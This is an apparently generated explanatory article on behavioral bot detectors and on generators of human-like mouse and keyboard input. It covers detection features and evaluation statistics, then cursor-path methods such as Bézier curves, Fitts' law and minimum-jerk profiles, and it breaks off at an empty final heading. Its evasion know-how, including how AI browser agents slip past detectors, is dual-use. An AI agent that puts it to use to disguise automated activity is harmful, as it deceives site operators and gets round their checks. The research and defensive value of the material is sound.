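# Generated human-like mouse and keyboard input against behavioral bot detectors

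## What do behavioral bot detectors record and score?

Behavioral bot detection distinguishes people from automated programs, or bots, on a website by how they move the cursor, click, type and scroll. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) cites an estimate that bots made up 51% of all web traffic in 2024. Websites long relied on CAPTCHAs, puzzles such as reading distorted letters, to keep unwanted bots out. *BeCAPTCHA-Type* (DeAlcala, Morales and colleagues, 2022) notes that better image recognition has made those puzzles less effective. A behavioral detector instead records the input a visitor makes while using the site and scores how much it resembles a person's. Sites usually combine the score with other evidence, such as the browser's configuration and the visitor's network address.

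*Mouse Dynamics Behavioral Biometrics* (Khan, Devlen and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea of recognizing people by how they handle keys to 19th-century telegraph offices, where a dispatcher could identify operators by the rhythm of their keying. Much of the later research on typing and mouse movement served authentication, which means checking that the person at the keyboard is the owner of the account. Bot detection borrowed the measurements but needs a model of people in general, because it checks whether any person made the input. How long this can work depends on the quality of *generators*, which are programs that produce artificial input meant to resemble a person's.

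### The events of one visit

Whenever the mouse or keyboard is used, the browser passes short records called events to the page's scripts. A site collects these events by adding a script with event listeners, functions that run each time an event of a chosen type occurs. On the test website that Wang and colleagues built, such a script sent the events to a server for storage. The resulting time-stamped list is the *event stream*.

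When a visitor moves the cursor to a search field, the browser fires a series of mousemove events. According to *Pointer Events*, a browser specification from the World Wide Web Consortium, each event records the cursor's position on the screen and within the browser window, the buttons currently down, and any modifier key held, such as Shift. The specification leaves the rate of these events to the browser, device and platform, so two people who make the same movement can produce very different numbers of events. The browser also fires pointer events, which add the device type and pressure. For an ordinary mouse, which cannot sense pressure, the browser reports 0.5 while a button is down and 0 otherwise.

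The click produces mousedown, mouseup and click events, in that order. Just after the mousedown, the search field gains focus, which means it will receive the typing, and the browser fires a focus event. The click still registers if the cursor moves slightly between press and release, which helps people with unsteady hands.

Typing a letter produces four events, which W3C's *UI Events* (2026) lists in the order keydown, beforeinput, input and keyup. The beforeinput and input events mark the change to the text. A key event records both the key's meaning under the current keyboard layout and its physical position on the keyboard. If the visitor holds the key down, the keydown event repeats with a flag that marks it as a repeat. Turning the mouse wheel produces wheel events, which give the direction and amount of each turn, and the page's movement produces scroll events.

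Browsers also mark every event as trusted or untrusted, and events that a page's own script creates are untrusted. Detectors can use this mark to catch bots that work only through such scripts, but many bots use automation tools, which are software that drives a real browser by commands. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded AI agents (language models that operate a browser to carry out a task) and note that the agents' tools generate trusted events. To detect such bots, a detector has to use the order, timing and shape of the input.

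This research often groups input events into two units. A *trace* holds the events of one action, such as one cursor movement or one typed sentence. A *session* holds all the events of one visit, including the pauses between actions.

### From events to features

Raw lists of coordinates and times are hard to compare, so most detectors first reduce them to features, numbers that each summarize one property of the input. Khan and colleagues describe the usual process, in which software groups events into actions, such as a movement, a drag or a scroll, and computes features for each action. Researchers decide where one movement ends and the next begins, typically with a time limit or a fixed number of points, so the same recording can yield different values in different studies.

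The five cursor samples below illustrate the arithmetic. Positions are in pixels relative to the start of the movement. A real trace would usually contain more samples at shorter and less regular intervals.

| Time (ms) | x | y | Distance from previous sample | Speed (pixels per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 50 | 40 | 30 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 120 | 30 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 150 | 160 | 0 | 50 | 1,000 |
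| 200 | 180 | 0 | 20 | 400 |

The distance between neighboring samples is √((x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)²), and the four distances add up to a path of 200 pixels. Three features follow:

- *Path efficiency* is the straight-line distance from start to end divided by the length of the path: 180 / 200 = 0.90.
- *Maximum deviation* is the largest distance between the path and that straight line. The line here runs along y = 0, so the deviation is 30 pixels.
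- *Peak speed* is the highest speed between two samples: 80 pixels in 0.05 seconds, or 1,600 pixels per second.

A script that covered the same 180 pixels in four equal steps would produce an efficiency of 1, a deviation of 0 and a constant speed of 900 pixels per second. Acceleration is the change in speed over time, and jerk is the change in acceleration over time. In the table, the speed rises by 600 pixels per second within 50 milliseconds, an acceleration of 12,000 pixels per second squared. Detectors often also compute the mean, spread and extremes of each quantity, so a few measurements yield dozens of features.

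Typing features come from the times at which keys are pressed and released. Suppose the visitor presses "h" at 0 milliseconds and releases it at 90, then presses "i" at 70 and releases it at 160. The *hold time*, from pressing a key to releasing it, is 90 milliseconds for both letters. The *inter-key interval*, from pressing one key to pressing the next, is 70 milliseconds. The visitor pressed "i" 20 milliseconds before releasing "h", and this overlap is called *rollover*. Names for these measurements differ between papers. DeAlcala and colleagues call the press-to-press time "inter-press latency" and use "inter-key latency" for the time from releasing one key to pressing the next, which would be −20 milliseconds here.

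Rollover, pressing a key before releasing the previous one, is useful to a detector because people do it often and simple programs do not. *Observations on typing from 136 million keystrokes*, by Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, studied 168,000 volunteers and found rollover "surprisingly prevalent". *The traits of fast typists discovered by analysing 136 million keystrokes*, Aalto University's summary of the study, reports that most people type 30 to 60 words per minute and that the fastest rely on rollover. At five characters per word, 30 to 60 words per minute is one character every 200 to 400 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues often saw rollover among the 56 students in their experiment, as the sequence down-down-up-up. A program that releases each key before pressing the next produces down-up-down-up. The absence of rollover in a single short word proves little, though, because slow typists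 may also release each key before pressing the next.

Other features describe a whole session. *Event rate* is the number of events per second, usually counted over mousemove events. *Pacing* is the timing between actions, such as the pause for reading or the delay before answering a new form field. Choudhary and colleagues compute 17 numerical features from each session, and Wang and colleagues compute 50. Some features can't be measured in every session. Some AI agents paste text or set a field's value directly, leaving no keystrokes to time, and a person solving a visual puzzle may never touch the keyboard. Both groups' detectors therefore also receive markers for missing features, and the absence of a kind of event can itself count as evidence.

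Choudhary and colleagues estimate from recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs that human path efficiency averages 0.55, clicks last 110 milliseconds and mouse events arrive at 15 per second. Someone filling in a tax form or reading a long article would produce different figures, so a detector built on one kind of page may misjudge visitors on another.

### From features to a decision

The simplest detector is a fixed threshold, a limit on one feature that its designer chose in advance. Khan and colleagues survey authentication systems, including one for six users that relies on click durations and a band of 1.5 standard deviations. Thresholds take little computation and are easy to explain, but people vary too much for one number to separate them from programs. When Choudhary and colleagues reduced a detector to mouse event rate alone, it recognized only 70% of unmodified AI agent sessions,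 because some people also produce few mouse events.

A *behavioral classifier* is a model that weighs many features together. Developers commonly train it on samples labeled human or bot, and the training finds the combinations of features that separate the two. Some newer detectors have more classes. Wang and colleagues trained theirs to distinguish people from seven AI agents and the agents from each other. Their model adds up the results of many small decision trees.

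A two-class model is trained on both human and bot samples, but the bots that matter may be ones nobody has recorded. A one-class model trains only on human input and treats anything outside the range it has learned as suspicious, but in practice good imitations fall within that range. DeAlcala and colleagues compared the two approaches on artificial typing, using a support vector machine for both. The one-class version was right about 50% of the time on a test with equal numbers of human and artificial samples, no better than guessing. The two-class version reached 77 to 100%. *BeCAPTCHA* (2020) found a related weakness with finger movements on touchscreens, where samples from a neural network fooled a one-class model more often than handcrafted ones did.

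That comparison somewhat overstates the two-class model's advantage, since its training data came from the same generators as the test samples. It still explains why the one-class model failed. The generators drew their timings from human statistics, so each value looked ordinary on its own, and only a model trained on both human and generated input could learn what was wrong with the combinations.

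Most classifiers output a score, for instance a number from 0 to 1 for how likely the input is to be automated, and the site picks a cutoff above which it acts. It may block the session, present an extra puzzle or just log the event. Some automated sessions can pass even when their average score is above the cutoff. Choudhary and colleagues ran a small neural network, trained on people and simulated bots, on 1,025 AI agent sessions. The average score was 0.633, above the cutoff of 0.5, but 39.1% of the sessions scored below the cutoff and passed as human.

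A *false positive* is a person whom the detector flags as automated, and a *false negative* is an automated session that it passes as human. Lowering the cutoff trades false negatives for false positives, and the balance depends heavily on how common bots are. If 100 of 10,000 visits are automated, a detector that catches 95% of the bots and flags 1% of the people will flag 95 bots and 99 people, so more than half of its alarms are wrong. A detection rate alone is therefore a poor measure of a detector. In experiments by Choudhary and colleagues, one single-feature detector caught every AI agent by labeling every session as an agent. Researchers often compare detectors across all cutoffs at once using AUC, the chance that a random automated sample gets a more machine-like score than a random human one.

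Behavioral detectors mistake some visitors for bots more often than others. Browsers fire a click event when someone activates a button from the keyboard, as W3C requires, so a person who navigates without a mouse produces clicks with no cursor movement before them. A detector that relies on mouse features can therefore misclassify this visitor as a script.

### What an attacker knows and controls

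Whether a detector resists imitation, or a generator defeats it, depends on what the attacker knows about the detector. An attacker who has the model can calculate which small changes to the input would lower the score. An attacker who sees only verdicts must submit samples to find out which ones pass, which takes many attempts and may attract attention. An attacker who knows the features but not the model can match those measurements to human values. An attacker with none of this can only imitate people in general, and may miss something the detector measures. Partial knowledge is a realistic assumption for many sites, because the recording script runs in the visitor's browser, where an attacker can inspect which events it collects, while the model often runs on the site's server.

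An attacker's control over how input reaches the browser matters as much as their knowledge of the detector. Automation tools send mouse and key events through the browser's programming interfaces, but input can also come through the operating system or from a physical device that acts as a mouse. The route can leave traces regardless of how the pointer moves. Choudhary and colleagues assume an attacker who knows every feature the model uses, cannot see inside the model and works only within one automation tool, Playwright. Their finding that no agent session escaped detection applies to that attacker, and they explicitly exclude input from the operating system or hardware.

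### Who generates human-like input

Attackers have the most obvious motive for making automated browsing look ordinary. Wang and colleagues list credential stuffing (trying stolen passwords on many accounts), mass copying of content, and buying up scarce goods for resale. Researchers who measure the web with automated browsers have a better reason: they need the pages that a normal visitor would get, and a site that detects the bot may block it or serve something else. Developers of AI agents have a commercial interest, since an agent that sites block cannot complete tasks such as booking a flight.

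Defenders also build generators, because labeled recordings of real bots are scarce. In *BeCAPTCHA-Mouse*, Acien, Morales and colleagues (2020) synthesized mouse movements and trained a detector on both the synthetic and real ones. DeAlcala and colleagues did the same for typing. Choudhary and colleagues simulated 5,000 bots by drawing their feature values directly from chosen probability distributions. They acknowledge that their results for telling people from bots hold relative to that simulation, whereas their AI agent sessions were real recordings. The same caution applies to much of the field, because researchers often test detectors on bots they made themselves.

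## How can we tell whether generated input looks human?

Researchers usually give a detector a mix of human and generated input and count its mistakes. The result depends on what the detector was trained on, and papers often fail to distinguish three tests. The first uses a *frozen detector*, which is used as released, without training on the generator being tested. The second uses a *retrained detector*, which has been trained on samples from that generator. The third is a test of *transfer*, which measures how well a detector trained on some generators works on one it has not seen.

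An invented example shows how the same generated input can pass one detector and fail another. A website flags any cursor movement whose path is almost perfectly straight. A programmer writes a generator that bends every path but moves the cursor at constant speed. The website's frozen rule accepts all of these movements, but a detector retrained on them catches nearly all of them, because people speed up and slow down. Another programmer's generator varies the speed but bends every path by exactly five pixels. The detector retrained on the first generator's movements accepts these, but any detector trained on the second generator's output would catch them because the bends are identical.

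### What each test proves

Acceptance by a frozen detector shows only that the input passes that detector's features and cutoff. This matters to anyone who faces the detector today, but it is weak evidence that the input looks human, since the detector may not measure the property that the generator gets wrong. In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026), the frozen detector of Wang and colleagues scored sessions with a heuristic generator, built from hand-written rules, as human. A retrained detector separated the same generator's movements from human ones almost perfectly. The frozen detector's features count cursor activity but leave out cursor speed and acceleration, so plenty of movement was enough to pass.

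If a retrained detector can tell generated input from human input, the two differ in some way its features capture. A site can exploit that difference only if it has samples from the generator, or from one with the same flaw. If the retrained detector fails, the result applies only to that model, those features and that amount of data. In *Turing Test on Screen*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) count generated input as passing a given detector when that detector's accuracy is near 50%. In their tests on social media apps, swipes adapted from human recordings lowered the accuracy of the best single-feature rule to 72%, but a model combining 24 features still classified 94.5% of the swipes correctly.

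When a detector trained on older generators fails to catch a new one, the new generator lacks the flaws the detector learned, but it may have worse flaws of its own. For example, if a detector has learned that bots move too smoothly, it will score a generator with very shaky movements as more human than any person. Poor transfer is still a problem for defenders because they rarely have samples of the newest generator.

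### AUC and equal error rate

To compute AUC, researchers pair every automated sample with every human one and take the share of pairs in which the automated sample scores as more machine-like, with ties counting half. Suppose two human movements score 0.2 and 0.6, and two generated ones score 0.5 and 0.9. The generated movement scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots the share of bots caught against the share of people flagged as the cutoff moves. AUC therefore includes performance at cutoffs that no site would use, such as one that flags half of all people.

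The *equal error rate* is a detector's error rate at the cutoff where the share of people it flags equals the share of bots it passes. If a cutoff flags 10 of 100 people and passes 10 of 100 bots, the equal error rate is 10%. Guessing gives 50%, and lower is better. Researchers normally find this cutoff using the test data's labels, which a detector in real use does not have. In *FETA*, Georgiev, Eberz and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on a system that recognizes a phone's owner by their swipes. The error was 8.7% with a cutoff chosen on the test data and 10.2% with one chosen on the training data.

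*BeCAPTCHA* reports equal error rates for setups close to all three tests, using the same kind of generated swipe. A neural network produced the swipes, and the detectors used touch and motion-sensor data. The error rate was 23.2% for a detector trained only on people, 10.1% for one trained on people and handcrafted swipes, and 0.8% for one trained on the network's own swipes. With touch data alone, the human-only detector had an error rate of 46.7%, which fell to 4.1% after retraining. The 46.7% alone would make the swipes seem nearly indistinguishable from human ones.

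### The classifier two-sample test

Two finite samples always differ a little by chance, so researchers need to know how far above guessing a retrained detector must score to show a real difference. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) analyzes a procedure for this and proposes it for judging generators. The researcher labels equal numbers of human and generated samples, shuffles them, trains a classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. If both kinds come from the same distribution, the classifier can only guess, so its accuracy on n test samples averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). An accuracy that exceeds 0.5 by much more than this standard deviation is evidence of a real difference.

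With 100 held-out samples, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the accuracy must exceed about 58% to be significant at the usual 5% level. If a flaw in the generator lets the classifier reach 55% accuracy in the long run, a test on 100 samples would detect it about 26% of the time, and a test on 1,000 samples about 94% of the time, by Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that small data sets have a further disadvantage, because the samples used to train the classifier cannot also be used to test it.

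A nonsignificant result therefore does not prove that a generator is human-like. Nilforushan and colleagues ran an AUC version of the test on completed web forms, with only 11 human sessions from six people. For pacing, the AUC was 0.59, which did not differ significantly from the result with shuffled labels. They warn that this "does not establish human equivalence". To support a claim of equivalence, a study would have to state the largest difference that its data can rule out.

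The coin-toss calculation also assumes that the held-out samples are independent. A thousand movements from three people are not independent samples of human behavior, and treating them as if they were makes chance differences look significant.

### What an AUC implies about the distributions

*Total variation distance*, or TV, measures how far apart two distributions are, whatever detector one uses. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same input. To compute it, add up the absolute differences in probability over all possible inputs and halve the sum. In this invented example, every movement ends in one of three ways:

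| End of the movement | People | Generator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight onto the target | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Slight curve | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Overshoot and correction | 40% | 20% | 20 points |

The differences add up to 40 points, so TV is 0.20. With equal numbers of people and bots, the lowest possible error rate is (1 − TV)/2, here 40%. Schnell (2026) stresses in *Who Wrote This?* that no classifier can get below this limit, because the observation doesn't contain the information needed. A detector can do better only by observing more, such as the speed of the movement as well as its end.

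TV also limits AUC. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that every detector satisfies

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) derives the bound for text, but it holds for any two distributions. At any cutoff, the share of bots caught can exceed the share of people flagged by at most TV. If we plot the first share against the second on a unit square, the detector's curve can't rise more than TV above the diagonal. This rules out a triangle in the top-left corner with two sides of length 1 − TV and an area of (1 − TV)²/2, so the area under the curve (AUC) is at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2. In the example, the best detector has an AUC of 0.65, and the bound is 0.68.

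Solving the inequality for TV turns a measured AUC into a minimum distance:

TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUC)).

Nilforushan and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.72 for a neural mouse generator, which implies a TV of at least about 0.25, ignoring sampling error. The measurement doesn't give a useful upper limit on TV, because a better classifier or richer features might separate the same movements more sharply. Even when one detector's AUC is 0.5, TV can be large if that detector uses the wrong features.

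### Evidence from many movements

A weak signal in one movement can become a strong one over a session. Take a detector with an AUC of 0.72 for single movements, and assume that its scores follow a normal distribution for people and for bots, that both distributions have the same spread, and that movements are independent. The AUC then fixes the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

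d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC) = √2 × 0.583 ≈ 0.82.

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. If a site accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, its cutoff lies 2.33 standard deviations above the human average. The average bot scores 0.82 standard deviations above the human average, so the site catches only bot movements that score about 1.5 standard deviations higher still, which is about 7% of them.

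If the detector averages the scores of ten movements, the gap between the human and bot averages stays the same, but the random spread shrinks by a factor of √10, so the separation grows from 0.82 to about 2.61 standard deviations. The average bot session now lies above the cutoff of 2.33, and the detector catches about 61% of the bots at the same false-positive rate. Chakraborty and colleagues prove more generally that, with enough independent samples, the best detector approaches perfect accuracy for any TV above zero. The number of samples they derive grows with 1/TV², so if a generator halves the distance, the detector has to collect about four times as many.

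Movements in one session are not independent, however. The same hand makes them all, with the same mouse and on the same page. Someone with unusually steady hands may look slightly machine-like in every movement, and averaging does not remove that error. A generator may likewise keep one speed setting for a whole visit. If every pair of scores in a session has correlation ρ, the separation after n movements is d′ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)). The share of bots caught at a 1% false-positive rate then changes as follows:

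| Correlation ρ | 1 movement | 10 movements | Unlimited movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 61% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 33% | 61% |
| 0.3 | 7% | 17% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 11% | 12% |

Touchscreen measurements suggest that the correlation can be high. When Georgiev and colleagues averaged the scores of consecutive swipes, the equal error rate fell from 8.2% for one swipe to 5.9% for two and just under 3% for twelve. Under the assumptions above, the rate for independent swipes would have been about 2.5% for two and below one in a million for twelve. The measured decline corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6. Their system distinguished phone owners from other people, so the correlation may be different for bots, but it suggests that the 61% is optimistic for a detector that simply averages scores.

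A detector that examines how movements relate to each other can do better, because a person's movements depend on one another. Suppose half of all people always move fast and the other half always move slowly, while a generator chooses between fast and slow at random for each movement. A test on single movements would give this generator a perfect result, since people as a group and the generator are both fast half the time. A test on sessions of ten movements would expose it, because no person ever mixes the two speeds and the generator mixes them in 99.8% of sessions.

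### What distorts the tests

The choice of data can change a result as much as the choice of generator. Georgiev and colleagues tested one kind of swipe-recognition system in two ways, each with 40 users. When they mixed phone models, drew training swipes at random from all sessions and let the "attackers" appear in the training data, the equal error rate was 4.9%. When they used one phone model, took training and test swipes from separate sessions and kept the attackers out of the training data, it was 13.8%. The size of this gap applies only to recognizing phone owners, but tests of generators can have the same faults.

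The most common problem is having too few human subjects. Suppose a study records thousands of movements from three people who all use trackpads. A generator that imitates mouse users well will look artificial compared with them, and recording more movements from the same three people will not help. Nilforushan and colleagues had three people in their held-out mouse data, so their AUC of 0.72 is better evidence about those three than about people in general. Schnell's point that writing has no single human distribution holds for mouse and keyboard input too, so a result always concerns particular people in a particular setting.

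Another fault is to let the same people appear in both training and test data, which allows the classifier to recognize individuals. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 meters per second, and two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2. If recordings of all four appear in the training data, the model can match each speed to a known person and be right every time. It does no better than guessing on people it has not seen. In real data on physical activities, with two subjects, the error was 2% when each person's recordings appeared in both training and test data, and 27% when they appeared in only one of the two.

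A bot detector can take the same shortcut by recognizing people from its training data and labeling their input human. *BeCAPTCHA* drew its test samples at random from all swipes, so one person's swipes could appear in both the training and test data, and its error of 0.8% after retraining may be too low. Keeping each person's swipes in only one set does not prevent every leak. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* warns that developers who keep adjusting a model after looking at the test results carry information from the test data into the model. Developers of generators can make a similar mistake by trying many versions and publishing the one that happened to score closest to human.

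A classifier can also distinguish human from generated input by differences in how they were recorded. Suppose laboratory software records people 125 times per second, while a browser script records the generator 60 times per second. A classifier can then reach an AUC of 1 from the gaps between events alone, which are 8 milliseconds for people and about 17 for the generator. Even similar devices can produce distinguishable recordings. Georgiev and colleagues trained a model to identify which of nine iPhone models had recorded a swipe, and it was right 44% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. For mouse movements, Khan and colleagues describe a replication of two identification systems in which error rates rose when training and test data came from different devices. Converting all recordings to the same rate removes the difference in sampling rate, but it may also smooth out real differences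 in movement and so make the generator look more human than it is.

Different tasks have a similar effect. If people play a game with small, distant targets while the generator fills in a form, the classifier may learn to tell them apart by movement length and target size. A fair comparison gives people and the generator the same start and end points on the same page.

Shuffling the labels does not reveal faults of this kind, because it breaks the link between the labels and every clue, including the misleading one. A better check is to run the same test on two groups of people, one recorded with each setup. If the classifier can tell the two groups apart, part of its success against the generator comes from differences between the recording setups.

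## How are cursor paths made from curves and motor models?

The simplest way for a program to reach a button is to move the cursor in a straight line at constant speed. Goßen, Jonker and colleagues (2021), in *HLISA*, recorded Selenium, a browser automation tool, doing this and then clicking the exact center of the button. Their own mouse movements sped up at the start, slowed down near the end and followed a slightly jittery curve, and their clicks hardly ever landed in the center. A detector can catch Selenium's movement with a single threshold, because people very rarely move the cursor in a perfectly straight line at constant speed.

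Heuristic generators fix these faults one at a time. They can take the path's shape from a curve, its duration from a law of human movement, and its changes in speed from a motor model, which is a mathematical description of how people move.

### Bézier curves and splines

A Bézier curve is a smooth curve that depends on a few control points. The cubic version has four. It starts at P₀ and ends at P₃, while P₁ and P₂ pull it to one side:

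B(t) = (1 − t)³P₀ + 3(1 − t)²t P₁ + 3(1 − t)t² P₂ + t³P₃

The parameter t runs from 0 to 1, and each position on the curve is a weighted average of the four control points. For a movement between two points 600 pixels apart, the control points might be (0, 0), (150, 60), (450, 60) and (600, 0). At t = 0.5 their weights are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, which puts the cursor at (300, 45). The path is about 610 pixels long, so its efficiency is 0.98. A generator gives every movement a different bend by choosing the two middle points, P₁ and P₂, at random.

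Some generators use B-splines, which join several short curves smoothly and so allow more bends. Zhu and colleagues randomly scattered the control points of a B-spline around the straight line between start and target. They warn that detectors may recognize such paths if the scatter does not produce the curvature of human movements.

Neither kind of curve has a natural speed. A simple generator raises t in equal steps at equal time intervals, and the speed is then proportional to the length of the derivative:

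B′(t) = 3[(1 − t)²(P₁ − P₀) + 2(1 − t)t(P₂ − P₁) + t²(P₃ − P₂)]

In the example, the cursor's velocity is (450, 180) at the start, a speed of 485, and (675, 0) at the midpoint. The cursor therefore starts at 72% of its midpoint speed, whereas a hand starts from rest. It stops just as abruptly. Goßen and colleagues plotted a plain Bézier movement beside a human one and called the Bézier movement "still very artificial".

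### Fitts' law and the duration of a movement

People need more time to reach targets that are small or far away. Fitts' law, which the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1954, describes this relationship. MacKenzie (1995), in *Movement Time Prediction in Human-Computer Interfaces*, recommends this version:

duration = a + b × log₂(D/W + 1)

D is the distance to the target and W is the target's width. The logarithm measures the difficulty of the movement in bits. Researchers estimate a and b from experiments, and one set of mouse measurements gave a = −107 milliseconds and b = 223 milliseconds per bit. For a target 40 pixels wide and 600 pixels away, the difficulty is log₂(16) = 4 bits and the predicted duration is 785 milliseconds.

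If the distance doubles from 600 to 1,200 pixels, the predicted duration rises only to about 1,000 milliseconds. The web agent in *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026) makes duration proportional to distance, so it would double the duration.

However, the duration that Fitts' law predicts depends on which earlier study the equation comes from. For the same 4-bit movement, the six mouse equations that MacKenzie collected predict about 0.8 to 3 seconds. The law also describes averages. In a stylus experiment, MacKenzie found a correlation of 0.992 between difficulty and duration, but this was calculated from 16 averages of about 470 trials each. Single movements vary much more, so a generator that applies the formula exactly will make its durations too regular. The formula can also fail on very short movements. For a 10-pixel movement toward the 40-pixel target, the equation above predicts −35 milliseconds.

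### The minimum-jerk speed profile

Fitts' law gives the total duration but not the speed along the way. The minimum-jerk model fills this gap by assuming that people plan the smoothest possible movement, the one with the smallest total of squared jerk, or change in acceleration. The solution is a fifth-degree polynomial. It has six coefficients, and the position, speed and acceleration at the start and end supply the six conditions that fix them. For a movement that starts and ends at rest, the position is

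x(τ) = x₀ + (x₁ − x₀)(10τ³ − 15τ⁴ + 6τ⁵),

where x₀ is the start, x₁ is the target and τ is the share of the duration that has passed. The speed is the average speed times 30τ²(1 − τ)². This produces a symmetrical bell shape that peaks halfway, at 1.875 times the average. The table compares three ways to cover 600 pixels in 785 milliseconds:

| | Straight line, constant speed | Bézier curve, equal steps in t | Straight line, minimum jerk |
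|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at the start (pixels per second) | 764 | 617 | 0 |
| Speed at the midpoint (pixels per second) | 764 | 860 | 1,433 |
| Distance covered in the first tenth of the time (pixels) | 60 | 52 | 5 |

A generator can combine the two methods by replacing t in the Bézier formula with 10τ³ − 15τ⁴ + 6τ⁵. The cursor then follows the same curve but starts and ends at rest.

Good evidence shows that people produce roughly this speed profile in simple movements. Patwardhan, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant properties of upper limb movement trajectory control*, asked 13 people to move a virtual cursor, either with a handle on a tablet or by tensing forearm muscles. The speed profiles were bell-shaped in all conditions, even when participants could not see the cursor. But the targets in the tablet task were circles 5 centimeters wide, so hitting them took little precision.

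Fischer, Fleig and colleagues (2020), in *An Optimal Control Model of Mouse Pointing Using the LQR*, tested the polynomial model on 7,702 mouse movements by 12 people. It described the first rapid movement toward the target well, but not the small corrections that followed when the target was narrow. When stretched over the whole movement, the polynomial predicted a slow approach that reached the target only at the click, whereas people got close early and spent the rest of the time making corrections. For wide, easy targets, where people rarely need corrections, the model matched the position data. *Optimal Feedback Control for Modeling Human-Computer Interaction* (2021) notes a related limit, which is that changing the duration rescales the profile without changing its shape.

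Fischer and colleagues modeled the pointer as a mass on a damped spring. In their model, the user always applies the force that best balances closeness to the target against smoothness. The model's average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.21 for minimum jerk. Part of the gap arises because the researchers applied minimum jerk only to the first rapid movement and then held the pointer still, short of the target. Their own model did not reproduce the corrections well either.

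### The sigma-lognormal model

The sigma-lognormal model can represent corrections because it builds a movement from several overlapping pulses of speed. Each pulse rises quickly and falls more slowly, following a log-normal curve:

v(t) = D / (σ√(2π)(t − t₀)) × exp(−(ln(t − t₀) − μ)² / (2σ²))

Here D is the distance the pulse covers and t₀ is its starting time. μ sets the delay before the pulse takes effect, and σ sets its width and asymmetry. Two angles give the direction of movement at the start and end of the pulse. The cursor's velocity is the vector sum of all pulses.

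Suppose the first pulse covers 560 of the 600 pixels, with t₀ = 0, μ = −1 and σ = 0.3, with time in seconds. Its speed peaks at 0.34 seconds. A second pulse, with t₀ = 0.45, μ = −1.6 and σ = 0.3, covers the last 40 pixels. It begins when the first has a quarter of its distance left, so the two merge, and the correction appears as a shoulder on the falling side of the speed curve.

Acien and colleagues used the model in reverse, to break recorded movements into pulses. Their human example has large pulses early and small ones during the final correction, while a synthetic straight movement has wider, more symmetrical pulses. They call the speed profile the most significant setting of their hand-written generators, but in their results, bending the path fooled the detector at least as much as changing the speed profile did.

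The model can fit a given movement very closely, partly because there is no limit on how many pulses it can add. This is less helpful for generating a movement, which requires choosing the number, size and start time of the corrections. The formula does not supply these values, so they have to come from human recordings.

### Curvature, noise and rounding

People slow down where a path bends. *A Vexing Question in Motor Control* describes the two-thirds power law, which researchers found in repeated elliptical scribbles. Under this law, speed is proportional to curvature to the power of −1/3, so the hand moves half as fast where the path is eight times as curved. A generator that takes its shape from a Bézier curve and its speed from the minimum-jerk formula sets the two separately, so the cursor may move fastest at the sharpest bend. Aimed mouse movements may follow the law less closely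 than scribbles do, but a detector can learn the actual relationship from human data.

The curves and models above are also perfectly smooth, while human paths contain tremor and other small irregularities. Programmers often imitate these with random noise, which can itself be a sign of automation. In one imitation of human movement, Choudhary and colleagues added random jitter with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels to each step of a 15-step Bézier path. If a program draws the jitter independently for each position, the cursor can be 2 pixels too high in one sample and 2 pixels too low in the next. A hand has mass, so a small error usually persists over several samples.

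Adding an independent random error to each point on a cursor path, with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, leaves a pattern that is easy to measure. Each step between samples contains the new error minus the old one, and the following step contains that new error with the opposite sign. The errors in neighboring steps therefore have a correlation of −0.5, which makes the path zigzag. The error in each step also has the same spread at any cursor speed, √2 × 1.5 ≈ 2.1 pixels. It hardly shows in the middle of a movement, where steps may be 20 pixels long. Near the target, where the cursor might advance 1 pixel per sample, about a third of the steps would go backward.

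Smoother noise removes the zigzag, but its strength must still vary with speed, as it does in people. The normal distribution is a common choice for noise, but it is also a simplification. Goßen and colleagues used it in their tool and list it as a limitation, because human behavior does not follow a normal distribution.

Nilforushan and colleagues note that recorded traces come in whole pixels and milliseconds, while the formulas produce fractions. If a generator rounds each step separately, ten steps of 0.4 pixels all become 0 and the cursor never moves. To avoid this, Nilforushan and colleagues round the running position and adjust the steps so that none has zero length. At 60 events per second, the gaps between recorded events are mostly 16 or 17 milliseconds, so a generator that picks each gap at random between 8 and 25 milliseconds stands out. Coarse recording can also help a generator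 by hiding details it gets wrong. Goßen and colleagues found Firefox's mouse events too coarse to capture every detail of normal movement.

### Many bots with the same parameters

A generator with one fixed set of parameters can produce plausible single movements and still be recognizable across many visits, because it imitates only one person. Fischer and colleagues fitted the stiffness, damping and smoothness settings of their model to each participant and found clear differences between people. One participant combined high stiffness with a very low weight on smoothness, and another had the reverse.

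Random variation around a generator's fixed parameter values averages out over many movements, so a thousand sessions from the same program will have nearly identical averages, unlike sessions from a thousand people. A website can find this cluster by comparing visits, even if each visit looks normal when scored alone. A generator can draw new parameters for each session, but its developer then needs to know which combinations occur in real people.

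### Early imitation bots

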